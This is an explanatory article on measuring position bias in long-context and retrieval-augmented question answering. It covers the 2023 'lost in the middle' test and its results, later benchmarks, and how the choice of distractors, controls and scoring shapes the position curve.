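# Measuring position bias in long-context and retrieval-augmented question answering

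## What position bias is and the terms needed to measure it

Position bias is a change in a language model's accuracy caused by the order of the material in its input rather than its content. Suppose someone asks a model who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and pastes in twenty short Wikipedia passages. One passage, from a list of laureates, names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The other nineteen, on subjects such as Norwegian Americans or the physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer, do not contain the answer. The model answers correctly when the list of laureates comes first, but if the list is moved to tenth place without changing any text, the model gives a name from the passage that is now first.

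*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used this question to illustrate the layout of its test. The wrong answer is invented here, but errors of this kind were common in the models of the time. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) tested Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, on 2,655 such questions, each with twenty passages. Vicuna answered 71.9% correctly with the useful passage first, 47.3% with it tenth and 50.7% with it last. The 24.6-point gap between first and tenth place means that Vicuna answered at least about 650 questions correctly with the useful passage first but incorrectly with it tenth. When Vicuna failed with the useful passage tenth, the wording of its answer tended to match the first passage, even after the researchers shuffled the passages at random.

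Large recent models show much smaller gaps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also used twenty documents per question in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. In English, the difference between the best and worst places for the useful document was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. They drew the other nineteen documents at random, which probably makes the useful one easier to spot than in Vicuna's test, so the figures are not directly comparable.

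Li and colleagues also define a model as free of position bias if its average score on the same questions is about the same for any two orderings of the same pieces of text. This definition covers multiple-choice tests too, where the pieces are the answer options. In one multiple-choice setting, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct option moved from (A) to (B). A preference for an option label and poor performance on documents in the middle of the prompt need separate tests, because Li and colleagues found that most models did best on documents at either end, but best on options in first place only.

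### Documents, retrievers and readers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Coursera estimates that a million tokens is about 750,000 English words. The context window is all the text the model can draw on while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on.

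The size of the window determines how much text fits, but it does not guarantee that the model uses all of that text equally well. Vicuna's window held about 16,000 tokens, and twenty passages of at most 100 tokens each took up roughly an eighth of it, so a lack of space did not cause the drop from 71.9% to 47.3%.

Prompts full of separate documents come mostly from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection (such as a company's manuals or the web) for text relevant to the user's question and pastes what it finds into the prompt. The search component is called the retriever, and the language model that reads the documents and answers is called the reader. Position bias is a property of the reader, but how much it matters in practice also depends on the retriever, because the retriever's ranking usually decides where the useful document appears in the prompt.

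The gold document is the one document in the prompt that contains the answer. Every other document is a distractor. A hard distractor looks relevant to the question, as a biography of a later physics laureate does in the Nobel example, while a random distractor could be about anything. Test prompts normally contain one gold document, which makes its position easy to define. In working systems, however, a retriever may return several documents with the answer or none, as *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) points out.

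Long-context question answering can also mean asking about one long text, such as a contract, a novel or the transcript of a hearing. The passage with the answer then serves as the gold document, and its position is its distance from the start of the text. A single text is harder to experiment on than a set of independent passages, which a tester can reorder without changing what any of them means. Moving a paragraph from chapter two of a novel to chapter thirty may make both chapters hard to follow.

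### Causal attention

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation, and refines that list over many layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens as a weighted sum of their representations. In models that generate text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model adds minus infinity to the raw attention score of every later token before converting the scores into weights, which makes the weights on those tokens exactly zero.

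A later token can therefore use an earlier token's representation but cannot change it. If document A comes before document B, the model represents A without any information about B, but can use A when it represents B. In the reverse order, B is represented without information about A, so the answer, which comes after both, draws on different representations even though the documents are the same. The position of the question matters for the same reason. In a question-last prompt, the model encodes every document before it has the question, whereas in a question-first prompt it can use the question when encoding each document.

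Answer tokens can still attend directly to any earlier token, including those in the middle, which is why Liu and colleagues called the weakness there "perhaps surprising".

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much causal attention can lower accuracy. They gave 21 left-to-right models four multiple-choice reading tests. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage after them, which was close to the score with no passage at all. Encoder models, in which tokens can draw on text to both sides, showed almost no difference between the two orders (0.02 points). When the researchers blocked the option tokens from attending to the passage in the passage-first order, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Repeating the options after the passage in the passage-last order raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

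That is good evidence that causal attention produces this particular gap, but weaker evidence about the effect of document order. Ok and Lee moved the whole passage relative to the question and options, not one document among others. They also read the answer from a single next token, and the gap shrank by half when the models reasoned step by step first. Causal attention explains why order can matter, but we can't predict from it alone which position in a row of twenty documents will be worst.

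The order of documents can change a model's answer even when there are only two. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) paired a correct document with a contradictory one in its biomedical experiments. Reversing their order changed the answer in 11.4% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, though for one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, the 2.1-point difference could have been due to chance.

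### The position curve, primacy and recency

A position curve plots accuracy against the position of the gold document, with everything else held fixed. Primacy and recency summarize its shape. Primacy is accuracy with the gold document first minus accuracy with it in the middle. Recency is accuracy with the gold document last minus accuracy with it in the middle. When both are positive, accuracy is lower in the middle than at either end, a pattern usually called "lost in the middle".

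Many benchmarks report one average, and an average can hide the curve completely. Here are two invented models, each tested with twenty documents and the gold document in five different places (accuracy in percent):

| | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 75 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 70 | 60 |

Model A has zero primacy and zero recency, while model B has a primacy of 30 points and a recency of 25. Their mean accuracy is the same, so the mean alone would not show a buyer how they differ. Model B's accuracy would be 15 points higher than model A's behind a retriever that nearly always ranks the gold document first, and 15 points lower behind one that tends to rank it tenth.

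Tests with nearly the same mean accuracy can show different position effects. Hsieh and colleagues tested Vicuna with ten documents on two sets of questions, one drawn from Google searches and one about fictional people whose biographies another model had written. Mean accuracy was 60.4% on the search questions and 60.8% on the fictional people, and primacy was similar, at 19.5 and 16.5 points. But recency was −2.8 points on the search questions, where the last position was slightly worse than the middle, and +19.9 points on the fictional people, where the last position was the best of all. Because the model was the same in both tests, a position curve describes a model together with its test material, and it is risky to quote one as a fixed trait of the model.

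Primacy and recency also need separate figures because a model can have one without the other. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared a transformer with a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The transformer had a primacy of 5.2 points and a recency of 7.5. The state-space model had almost the same recency, 7.7, but a primacy indistinguishable from zero.

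Interpreting a curve also requires a floor and a ceiling. The floor is no-gold accuracy, which is accuracy when the gold document is absent. It shows what the model can recall or guess (closed-book accuracy is the version with no documents at all). The ceiling is gold-only accuracy, which is accuracy when the gold document is the only one in the prompt. For the transformer in *Mixing Matters*, the floor was 9.1% and the ceiling was 64.0%. A model with a very low ceiling can have a flat curve because it fails at every position.

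The terms primacy and recency come from the psychology of memory. People who study a list and then recall its items in any order do best on the first and last items and worst on those in the middle. Liu and colleagues trace this pattern, called the serial-position effect, to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments and a 1962 study by Bennet Murdock. When applied to language models, the terms describe only how performance varies with position, not why. People recall the list after it is gone, helped by having rehearsed the early items, while a model still has every document in its context window when it answers.

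Papers describe a document's position differently, which causes avoidable confusion. Many count from zero, so "position 9" of twenty is the tenth document. Others, such as *The Power of Noise* (2024), describe the gold document as near to or far from the question. "Near" then means the end of the document list if the question comes last in the prompt, and the beginning if it comes first.

### What a tester varies and what must stay fixed

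A tester can change the position of the gold document, the number of documents, or the position of the question. If two of them change at once, the tester cannot tell which one affected accuracy.

To vary the position of the gold document, the tester removes it from the list and reinserts it elsewhere, keeping the distractors in the same order. Behera and colleagues built ten prompts for each question this way, one for each possible position, all with the same nine distractors and the same token budget. Moving the gold document unavoidably shifts each distractor between its old and new positions by one place. Swapping the gold document with the document at the target position is worse because it also changes the order of the distractors.

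Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, found that the order of the distractors can change a model's answer to the same question even when the gold document stays first. They gave models five retrieved documents, totalling fewer than 1,000 tokens. Behera and colleagues also reordered the distractors, in a check on 200 questions, and average accuracy moved by at most 2.3 points. Both results can hold if some answers turn from right to wrong while others turn from wrong to right, so that the changes cancel out in the average. A tester who lets the order of the distractors vary therefore adds noise to every comparison between individual answers.

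Measuring the effect of the number of documents requires a separate experiment in which the gold document's position is fixed. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tests position and document count separately. One condition kept twenty documents and moved the gold document through five positions. The other kept the gold document first and used ten, twenty and then thirty documents, and accuracy hardly changed. This is thin evidence because it comes from 40 questions and a single model. First place was also the most favourable position for the gold document, so adding documents might still reduce accuracy when the answer is in the middle.

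Holding the gold document "in place" can mean fixing its distance from the start of the prompt or its distance from the question. When a question-last prompt grows from ten documents to thirty, a gold document that stays first gets further from the question, while one that stays last remains the same distance from the question but gets further from the start. The tester has to choose which distance to fix and report that choice. The added distractors should also be of the same kind as the old ones, since hard and random distractors may not reduce accuracy equally.

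When the question moves, every document should stay where it was. On 200 questions, Behera and colleagues found that moving the question from after the documents to before them reduced a state-space model's recency from 7.0 points to 1.0. The rest of the prompt can matter as much. An alternative template reduced a transformer's primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5. So the instructions, formatting, scoring rule and method of generating answers all have to stay the same across a comparison. The method is usually greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token instead of choosing one at random.

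## The standard test: moving one answer document among distractors

Many measurements of position bias derive from the 2023 experiment in which Liu and colleagues moved a gold document among distractors. An earlier test by Maor Ivgi and colleagues had compared only two positions for the useful paragraph, the start and a random place. Liu and colleagues used five fixed positions, enough to draw a rough curve, and released their code and data so that anyone could repeat the test on a new model.

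### How the test works

The questions come from NaturalQuestions-Open, a collection of queries people typed into Google, with answers human annotators marked in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues kept the 2,655 queries for which the annotators had marked a paragraph rather than a list or a table. Most accepted answers are short. For "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the only accepted answer is the string "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

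The gold document is the paragraph the annotators marked, cut to the length of a standard passage. Liu and colleagues give that length as at most 100 tokens in the paper but about 100 words in the notes published with the data, and the second figure fits the token counts better. A prompt with twenty documents averaged 2,946 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, or nearly 150 per document including its title. The average was 3,465 for LongChat, an open model with a 16,000-token window. Twenty documents therefore filled about a fifth of that window, rather than the eighth implied by 100 tokens per passage.

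Liu and colleagues used only hard distractors, the nineteen Wikipedia passages that a neural retriever called Contriever ranked highest among those containing none of the accepted answers. This filter only compares strings, so it can let through a passage that answers the question in other words. For example, a passage crediting the first Nobel Prize in Physics to "Röntgen", without his first names, would count as a distractor.

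The distractors stand in order of decreasing relevance, and the gold document goes into first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth place. The released script numbers these places 0, 4, 9, 14 and 19. In outline, the prompt looks like this:

```
Instruction: answer the question using only the search
results below, some of which may be irrelevant

Document 1 (Title: ...) text of the passage
Document 2 (Title: ...) text of the passage
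...
Document 20 (Title: ...) text of the passage

Question: who got the first nobel prize in physics
Answer:
```

The question comes last in the prompt, and the model generates its answer by greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted answer. This rule is easy to apply and needs no human judge, which matters because testing 2,655 questions at five positions produces 13,275 responses per model. But it is crude, and would mark "Wilhelm Röntgen" wrong if the only accepted answer were "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

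### The 2023 results with twenty documents

The table shows accuracy, in percent, for four of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5-Turbo came from OpenAI and Claude-1.3 from Anthropic, while LongChat-13B (16K) and MPT-30B-Instruct were open models. All four are long out of date, so their scores are now useful as history and as worked examples of how to read a position curve.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Closed-book | Gold-only |
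|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the curve that made the paper famous. If tenth place counts as the middle, its primacy is 22.0 points and its recency 9.4. Accuracy falls 18.6 points by fifth place and only another 3.4 by tenth. These five positions don't show whether accuracy dropped sharply as soon as the gold document moved to second place or declined gradually over the next few.

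The other models fit the "lost in the middle" description less well. LongChat had a primacy effect of 13.3 points but no recency effect, and it did worst when the answer document was fifteenth. Claude-1.3 did slightly better at both ends, but its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 4.2 points.

Claude-1.3's curve is nearly flat, but its accuracy fell at every position when distractors were added. It answered 76.1% of the questions correctly when given only the gold document and at most 60.1% with nineteen distractors, a loss of at least 16 points. MPT-30B-Instruct lost at least 25.6 points under the same change. A tester who looked only at the difference between positions would rate both models as robust and miss most of the loss in accuracy.

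Position also changed which model looked best. GPT-3.5-Turbo beat Claude-1.3 by 15.9 points when the gold document came first, but trailed it by 3.0 points when the document came tenth.

### Falling below closed-book accuracy

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no documents. With twenty documents, one of which contained the answer, its accuracy was 53.8% when that document was tenth and 55.4% when it was fifteenth. Chance could account for some of the larger drop, which is 2.3 points, or about 61 of the 2,655 questions. Still, the documents should have raised accuracy substantially, and on average they did not raise it at all when the answer was in either of these positions.

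A score below closed-book accuracy means that the model lost more correct answers than it gained when it was given the documents. Suppose that GPT-3.5-Turbo, given twenty documents with the gold document in tenth place, correctly answered 300 questions that it had missed closed-book. It must then have missed about 361 questions that it had answered correctly closed-book. A tester can't calculate the true numbers from the averages, but can get them by comparing the two runs question by question.

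The losses have a few plausible causes. The instruction told the model to use only the search results, so a model that overlooked the gold document had to either disobey or take an answer from a distractor. The distractors contained many names and dates of the right kind. The bias toward the first document that Hsieh and colleagues found in Vicuna may also have contributed, because in this design the first document is the most relevant-looking distractor whenever the gold document is elsewhere.

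The comparison isn't entirely clean, though, because the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as their documents. The closed-book prompt averaged 15 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, hardly more than the question itself. No-gold accuracy, measured with the full instruction and twenty distractors, would be a better floor.

How much a document improves accuracy also depends on how many of the answers the model learned in training. With the gold document tenth, LongChat scored 55.3%, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 53.8%, but this was 20.3 points above LongChat's own closed-book accuracy because it had learned far fewer of the answers. The questions came from Google searches and could be answered from Wikipedia, so a large model's training data probably included many of the facts. For questions about a company's private files, closed-book accuracy would be near zero, and a gold document in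 tenth place would still help a lot. The result is therefore weak evidence for leaving documents out of prompts in general.

### Looking up random identifiers

A model may answer wrongly in the document test because it fails to find the gold document, misunderstands it, or finds it but prefers a distractor. To test finding separately, Liu and colleagues built a second task, key-value retrieval, which uses text with almost no meaning. The prompt contains a list of key-value pairs in JSON, a plain-text format for data. Every key and value is a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits with hyphens, such as 2a8d601d-1d69-4e64-9f90-8ad825a74195. The prompt ends with one of the keys, and the model has to return its value.

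The model only has to find an exact match and copy the string next to it, which an ordinary program could do with a single text search. It can't have learned the pairs in training, so it would score effectively zero without the list, leaving no baseline to subtract. No distractor is partly correct. As in the document test, the tester moves the target pair up and down the list and changes the length by adding or removing other pairs.

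Liu and colleagues used lists of 75, 140 and 300 pairs, with 500 examples of each. Random identifiers break into many tokens, so these prompts are long. The 300-pair lists averaged 14,929 tokens with GPT-3.5-Turbo's tokenizer, about five times as many as twenty documents. Of the GPT-3.5-Turbo versions, only the one with a 16,000-token window could fit them.

Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at key-value retrieval at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% at its worst position with 300 pairs, but scored 100% when the key also appeared before the list. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct also did worst when the target was in the middle. For these models, position affected plain lookup as well as comprehension. A good score on key-value retrieval is weak evidence that a model will do well on real documents, since Claude-1.3 still lost 16 points or more when nineteen other passages surrounded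 the one it needed.

LongChat failed in a different way. With 140 pairs and the target near the start of the list, it tended to write code to look up the key instead of giving the value, which the researchers noticed only because they read the responses. Such a response counts as wrong under answer inclusion, so on an accuracy curve it looks like weakness at the start of the input.

Later work has questioned how general this kind of lookup is. *DENIAHL* (2024) reran the task and found the drop in the middle for LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, while GPT-3.5 mostly retrieved well across its whole window. Both models were close to perfect when the target was an ordinary sentence hidden in a long text. *DENIAHL* hypothesizes that LLaMA-2 7B did better on these sentences because ordinary language looks more like its training data than strings of random digits do. If so, the key-value task exaggerates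 how hard it is to find things in normal prose. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) varied the format while keeping the task the same, for instance by replacing the hyphens in the identifiers with "&" signs.

### Checks on the document test

Liu and colleagues tried to rule out several ways their design might have produced the curve. One worry was that some questions have more than one defensible answer, since their copy of Wikipedia dated from late 2018 and did not always agree with the annotations. For example, when the question is which American football team Robert Griffin III plays for, the annotated answer is "currently a free agent", but the answer in the Wikipedia passages is the Baltimore Ravens. A model that answers from such a distractor gets no credit, even though it has read the passage correctly. Liu and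 colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on questions that an earlier project had labelled unambiguous and got similar results.

Confusion between the gold document and similar distractors can't fully explain why accuracy depended on position. The researchers replaced the retrieved distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which makes the gold document easy to spot by the words it shares with the question. Every model scored higher, but accuracy still depended on position. The higher scores suggest that confusion between similar passages was part of the problem.

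The prompt calls the documents search results, which normally put the best match first, so a model might favour the top of the list for that reason. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and added a sentence saying that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold document came first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the curve kept its shape. Some of the advantage of first place may therefore have come from the ranking itself or from the models treating the list as ranked. The shuffle and the added sentence were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated.

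Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on only 500 questions with twenty documents each, because running all the experiments on it would have cost more than $6,000. GPT-4 was more accurate than any other model they tested, but it still did worse when the answer document was in the middle than when it was at the start or end.

"Lost in the Middle" also compared models with versions of the same model that accept longer inputs. With twenty documents, the scores of the 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo differed by at most 0.3 points at any position. For Claude-1.3 and its 100,000-token version, the largest difference was 0.2 points. A bigger window alone did not help a model use text that already fitted in the smaller one. If the two versions differ only in how much text they accept, this result is expected and provides little evidence about whether training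 on long inputs could flatten the curve.

These checks make it unlikely that ambiguous wording or ranked distractors caused the curve. But they all used questions from NaturalQuestions-Open, so they don't show how much the curve depends on this kind of question.

### What later tests kept and changed

By 2026 the finding was familiar enough to be used as a test for AI research agents. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked agents how accuracy depends on the position of relevant information, without giving them the original study's design or result. They then checked whether the agents' own experiments led them to the 2023 conclusion.

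Most tests that use separate documents still move one gold document among a fixed set of distractors. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* reused the released data and the scoring rule on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. Accuracy was 52.5% with the gold document first and between 32.5% and 40.0% elsewhere, but the gap between the first position and the next best is only five of the 40 answers.

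Li and colleagues tested the same five positions but took their questions from MLQA, a multilingual dataset, using 500 per language. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions averaged 3.1 points across eight recent models, compared with 22.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The random distractors may account for part of that drop.

Other studies tested different positions. *The Powerless Noise* (2026), a reproduction study with Llama 2 and MPT, used three positions, defined by distance from the question, and again found the lowest accuracy in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) used six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. *MGAL* (2026) used one long document instead of separate passages and recorded whether the answering paragraph fell at the beginning, middle or end. GPT-5 scored 80.4%, 78.9% and 80.2% in the three parts, while GLM-4.5 scored 72.1%, 64.4% and 66.9%.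 Claude Sonnet 4 reversed the usual pattern, with its best score in the middle (77.4%) and its worst at the end (71.8%). Three broad regions are easy to compare across texts of different lengths, but they would not reveal an effect confined to the very first passage, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's advantage was.

The scoring rule has drawn more serious criticism. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the NaturalQuestions-Open questions, the Contriever distractors and the five positions, and found that answer inclusion rewards long responses because they have more chances to contain an accepted string. Vicuna scored 8.2 points higher with the 2023 prompt than with one asking for a short phrase. Cutting both sets of responses to their first 20 words reduced the difference to 0.1 points. The paper replaced the rule with a second language model as judge, which sees the question,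 the accepted answers and the response, but not the documents or their order. Response length causes the most trouble in comparisons between models or prompts. It distorts the shape of a single model's curve only if it varies with the position of the gold document.

Ma and colleagues also removed the document numbers from the prompt, so that only the order of the text conveys position, and they report accuracy at the worst position alongside the mean. Liu and colleagues had proposed a small accuracy gap between the best and worst positions as the test of robustness. A model can close that gap by getting worse at the ends, but doing so doesn't raise its worst-position score.

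Changes of this size can alter the curve. With twenty documents, Hsieh and colleagues measured a primacy of 24.6 points and a recency of 3.4 for Vicuna. In one set of 452 questions, Ma and colleagues found that Vicuna scored 62.8% with the gold document first, 52.2% with it tenth and 63.5% with it last, a primacy of 10.6 and a recency of 11.3. Hsieh and colleagues used the version with a 16,000-token window, while Ma and colleagues used the version with a 4,000-token window, which the prompts nearly filled. The number of questions, the document numbering and the scoring also differed, so it is impossible to tell which difference changed the curve. Both experiments could be described as the "lost in the middle" test on Vicuna-7B with twenty documents, but that description is not detailed enough to reproduce either result.

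## Choosing questions, distractors, controls and scoring

Position tests differ in what the tester moves and in what surrounds it. Both affect what a dip in the position curve can show.

| Kind of test | What stays fixed as the answer moves | What a dip in the curve can show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted sentence | The filler text and the sentence | The model fails to find text that stands out |
| Planted fact without shared wording | The filler text and the fact | The model fails to find text that it must link to the question by meaning |
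| Natural question with separate documents | The distractors and their order | The model misses the right document among plausible ones, or prefers another |
| Several gold pieces | The pieces, and either their spacing or their place | Accuracy depends on where the evidence is or how far apart it is |
| The tester's own documents | The set of documents | The model has trouble with this material, though perhaps not with other material |

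### Planted sentences

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long text and asks a question about it. In a common version, the text is a collection of Paul Graham's essays, and the tester asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco. RULER, a benchmark from 2024, adds other kinds of needle, as well as tasks in which the model must trace or combine several items.

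These tests are easy to build and precise, because a needle can go at any depth in a text of any length. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) lists three drawbacks: a single sentence can carry only simple evidence, it is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it, and the task is a poor proxy for real work.

An easy test can hide a position effect. Behera and colleagues ran 50 of RULER's single-needle examples at a length of 2,000 tokens. Their transformer had a primacy of 12 points, but both of their state-space models scored 100% at every depth. Those perfect scores don't show whether the state-space models would treat all positions alike on a harder task.

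Most needles share words with the question, so a model can find them by matching strings. NoLiMa (for "no literal matching"), a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removes most of that overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

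This makes the task much harder. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 36.7% on NoLiMa and 86.4% on a more conventional question-answering task with 4,000-token inputs. At 32,000 tokens, the scores were 17.2% and 77.0%. These comparisons vary the input length, not the position of the answer. To measure the effect of position, a tester could use the layout in *HeadMem* (2026), which puts 58 needle-question pairs at five depths between 10% and 90% of the text. With 58 prompts at each depth, one answer changes the score by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between depths mean little.

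A wrong answer on NoLiMa is also ambiguous, since the model may have missed the needle or may lack information about where the opera house is. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version in which the model must cite the needle as well as answer. A correct citation with a wrong answer points to missing knowledge or faulty reasoning rather than a failure to find the needle.

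### Natural questions in other languages

The 2023 test used natural questions with separate documents, all in English. *bnContextQA* (Ahmad, Adiba and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar test in Bangla, with 350 questions and 30 passages for each. Native speakers chose the distractors by hand. Each distractor had to share the gold passage's topic and some of its vocabulary, resemble it in length and complexity, and contain no paraphrase of the answer.

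In Bangla, with ten passages, GPT-4.1-nano's exact-match score was 60.6% with the gold passage first, 41.0% with it fifth and 41.6% with it tenth. If fifth place counts as the middle, primacy is 19.7 points and recency only 0.6, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the curve as U-shaped, like the English one. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the other model they tested, did worst with the gold passage last. In this setting, there is good evidence for primacy but only weak evidence for a recovery at the end.

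*MGAL* uses United Nations reports in the six official languages. Paragraphs at the same position have the same meaning in every language, so a tester can compare languages while keeping content and position fixed. Comparing positions is harder because each paragraph stays in one position. The questions about the middle of a report are different from those about its beginning, and they may be easier or harder regardless of position.

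One *MGAL* task shows how surface cues can distort measurements of position bias. The researchers removed a sentence from a report and asked models to choose the right one to fill the gap. Most models did best in the middle of the document, the reverse of their pattern when answering questions. The researchers concluded that the models were relying on surface cues. Sentences at the start and end of a report tend to share stock phrasing and are easy to confuse, while those in between contain specific facts and names that match the neighbouring text. A tester who looked only at accuracy by position could wrongly conclude that these models read the middle of a document best.

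### Evidence in several places

Many real questions need more than one piece of evidence, so a single position can't describe where the evidence is in the prompt. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces LongPiBench, a benchmark in which each prompt contains about ten relevant pieces. In one task, the model gets a long table and has to list every row that contains a given country. The score is recall, the share of the correct rows that the model returns.

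To test the effect of position, the researchers divided the input into 16 segments and put all ten rows into one of them. To test the effect of spacing, they started with the rows next to each other and spread them out in 16 steps until they spanned the whole table. The inputs were about 32,000 tokens long.

Qwen2.5-7B returned 85.5% of the rows when they were adjacent in the first segment, 45.0% in the eleventh and 87.5% in the last. GPT-4o-mini returned between 96.0% and 100% in every segment, so it had almost no position bias by the usual measure. But its recall fell from 100% to between 70.5% and 86.5% when the rows were no longer adjacent, a drop that a test with one gold document would not have shown.

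Whether distance caused the loss is less clear. The smallest gap between rows is about 240 tokens by the benchmark's formula, and at that gap GPT-4o-mini had already lost 15.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95.0% to 39.0% at the same gap, and wider gaps made little further difference to either model. Copying one unbroken block of rows may just be much easier than picking out ten separate rows.

Multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts from several documents, raise the same problem. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) took such questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and gave models 20 documents for each. There are 190 ways to place two gold documents among 20 positions, and 4,845 ways to place four. The researchers tested eight or nine placements per question, five with the gold documents side by side. GPT-3.5-Turbo and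 MPT-7B, two older models, were generally more accurate when the gold documents were adjacent. A single curve can't summarize results like these, so a tester should report position and spacing separately and list the placements used.

### Tests built from one's own documents

A company that wants to know how a model will handle its own files can build a test from them. Dsouza, Glaze and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Context Windows*, describe a procedure called SWiM:

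1. A language model writes a short factual question and its answer from each document.
2. A person checks the pairs. The researchers found that they could not skip this step.
3. The tester places the answer document at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the input and fills the rest of the model's context window with other documents in random order.
4. A language model judges whether each response means the same as the reference answer.

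GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 scored perfectly at every depth on the needle test, but when the researchers used this procedure with questions about stories, both models did worse with the answer document in the middle. Most of the eight models tested did best with it at the very start or the very end.

SWiM has some weaknesses as a position test. The algorithm reshuffles the distractors for each position, which adds noise. Because the documents fill each model's window, models with larger windows are tested with more distractors, so scores are not directly comparable between models with different window sizes. A question written from one document, such as "What did the girl find in the attic?", may also have several answers once the prompt contains a hundred documents. The person who checks the questions should therefore know what else will be in the prompt.

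*What Works for 'Lost-in-the-Middle' in LLMs?* (Gupte, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) introduces GM-Extract, a test built from 92 control variables used at General Motors. Each document describes one variable. One score records whether the model names the right variable, and another whether it gives the number of the document that describes it. With 25 documents in a key-value format, Vicuna-7B named the right variable 63% of the time when it was in the first document, 36% in the fourth and 57% in the 22nd. It gave the right document number 48%, 2% and 52% of the time at those positions. If users rely on a model's citations to check its answers, the document-number score matters as much as the variable score.

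Format also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the same information as ordinary paragraphs, Vicuna's average for document numbers rose from 35% to 63%, although those prompts also had three fewer documents. The evidence is weaker than the number of responses suggests, because the test used only ten questions, each run 50 times at every position tested. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not how well it would do on other questions.

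### The gold document

The length of the gold document can change the position-bias curve. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) wrote three versions of each gold document. The small version held just enough to answer the question, and the medium and large versions added related material. They placed each version at different positions among about 20,000 tokens of distractors.

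On biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% when the small version of the document was at the start and 33% when it was near the end. With the large version, the scores were 84% and 65%. The model scored 96% when given either version alone, so the small version had the information needed to answer. All seven models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker on general-knowledge questions.

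Length may not be the only explanation. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a longer gold document also takes up a larger share of the input. It may also repeat the answer. Their published biomedical example asks where a genetic variant is located. The small version states the location once, while the large version adds two database rows that both contain it, giving a model three chances to find the answer. A tester could separate these explanations by padding the small version with related text that doesn't repeat the answer.

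In most tests it is enough to make the gold document about as long as the distractors and to report both lengths. An unusually short or long document might stand out regardless of its content.

Questions that a model can answer from memory flatten the curve, because the model gets them right wherever the gold document is. A tester can drop every question that the model answers correctly without documents, but then each model gets a different set of questions. Using facts that no model could have learned avoids this problem. Invented names work, and private files may too. For LongPiBench's programming task, Tian and colleagues disguised the names in the documentation of common Python libraries so that models had to read it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* instead adds a second planted sentence that contradicts common knowledge, so a model whose answer follows that sentence must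 have read it.

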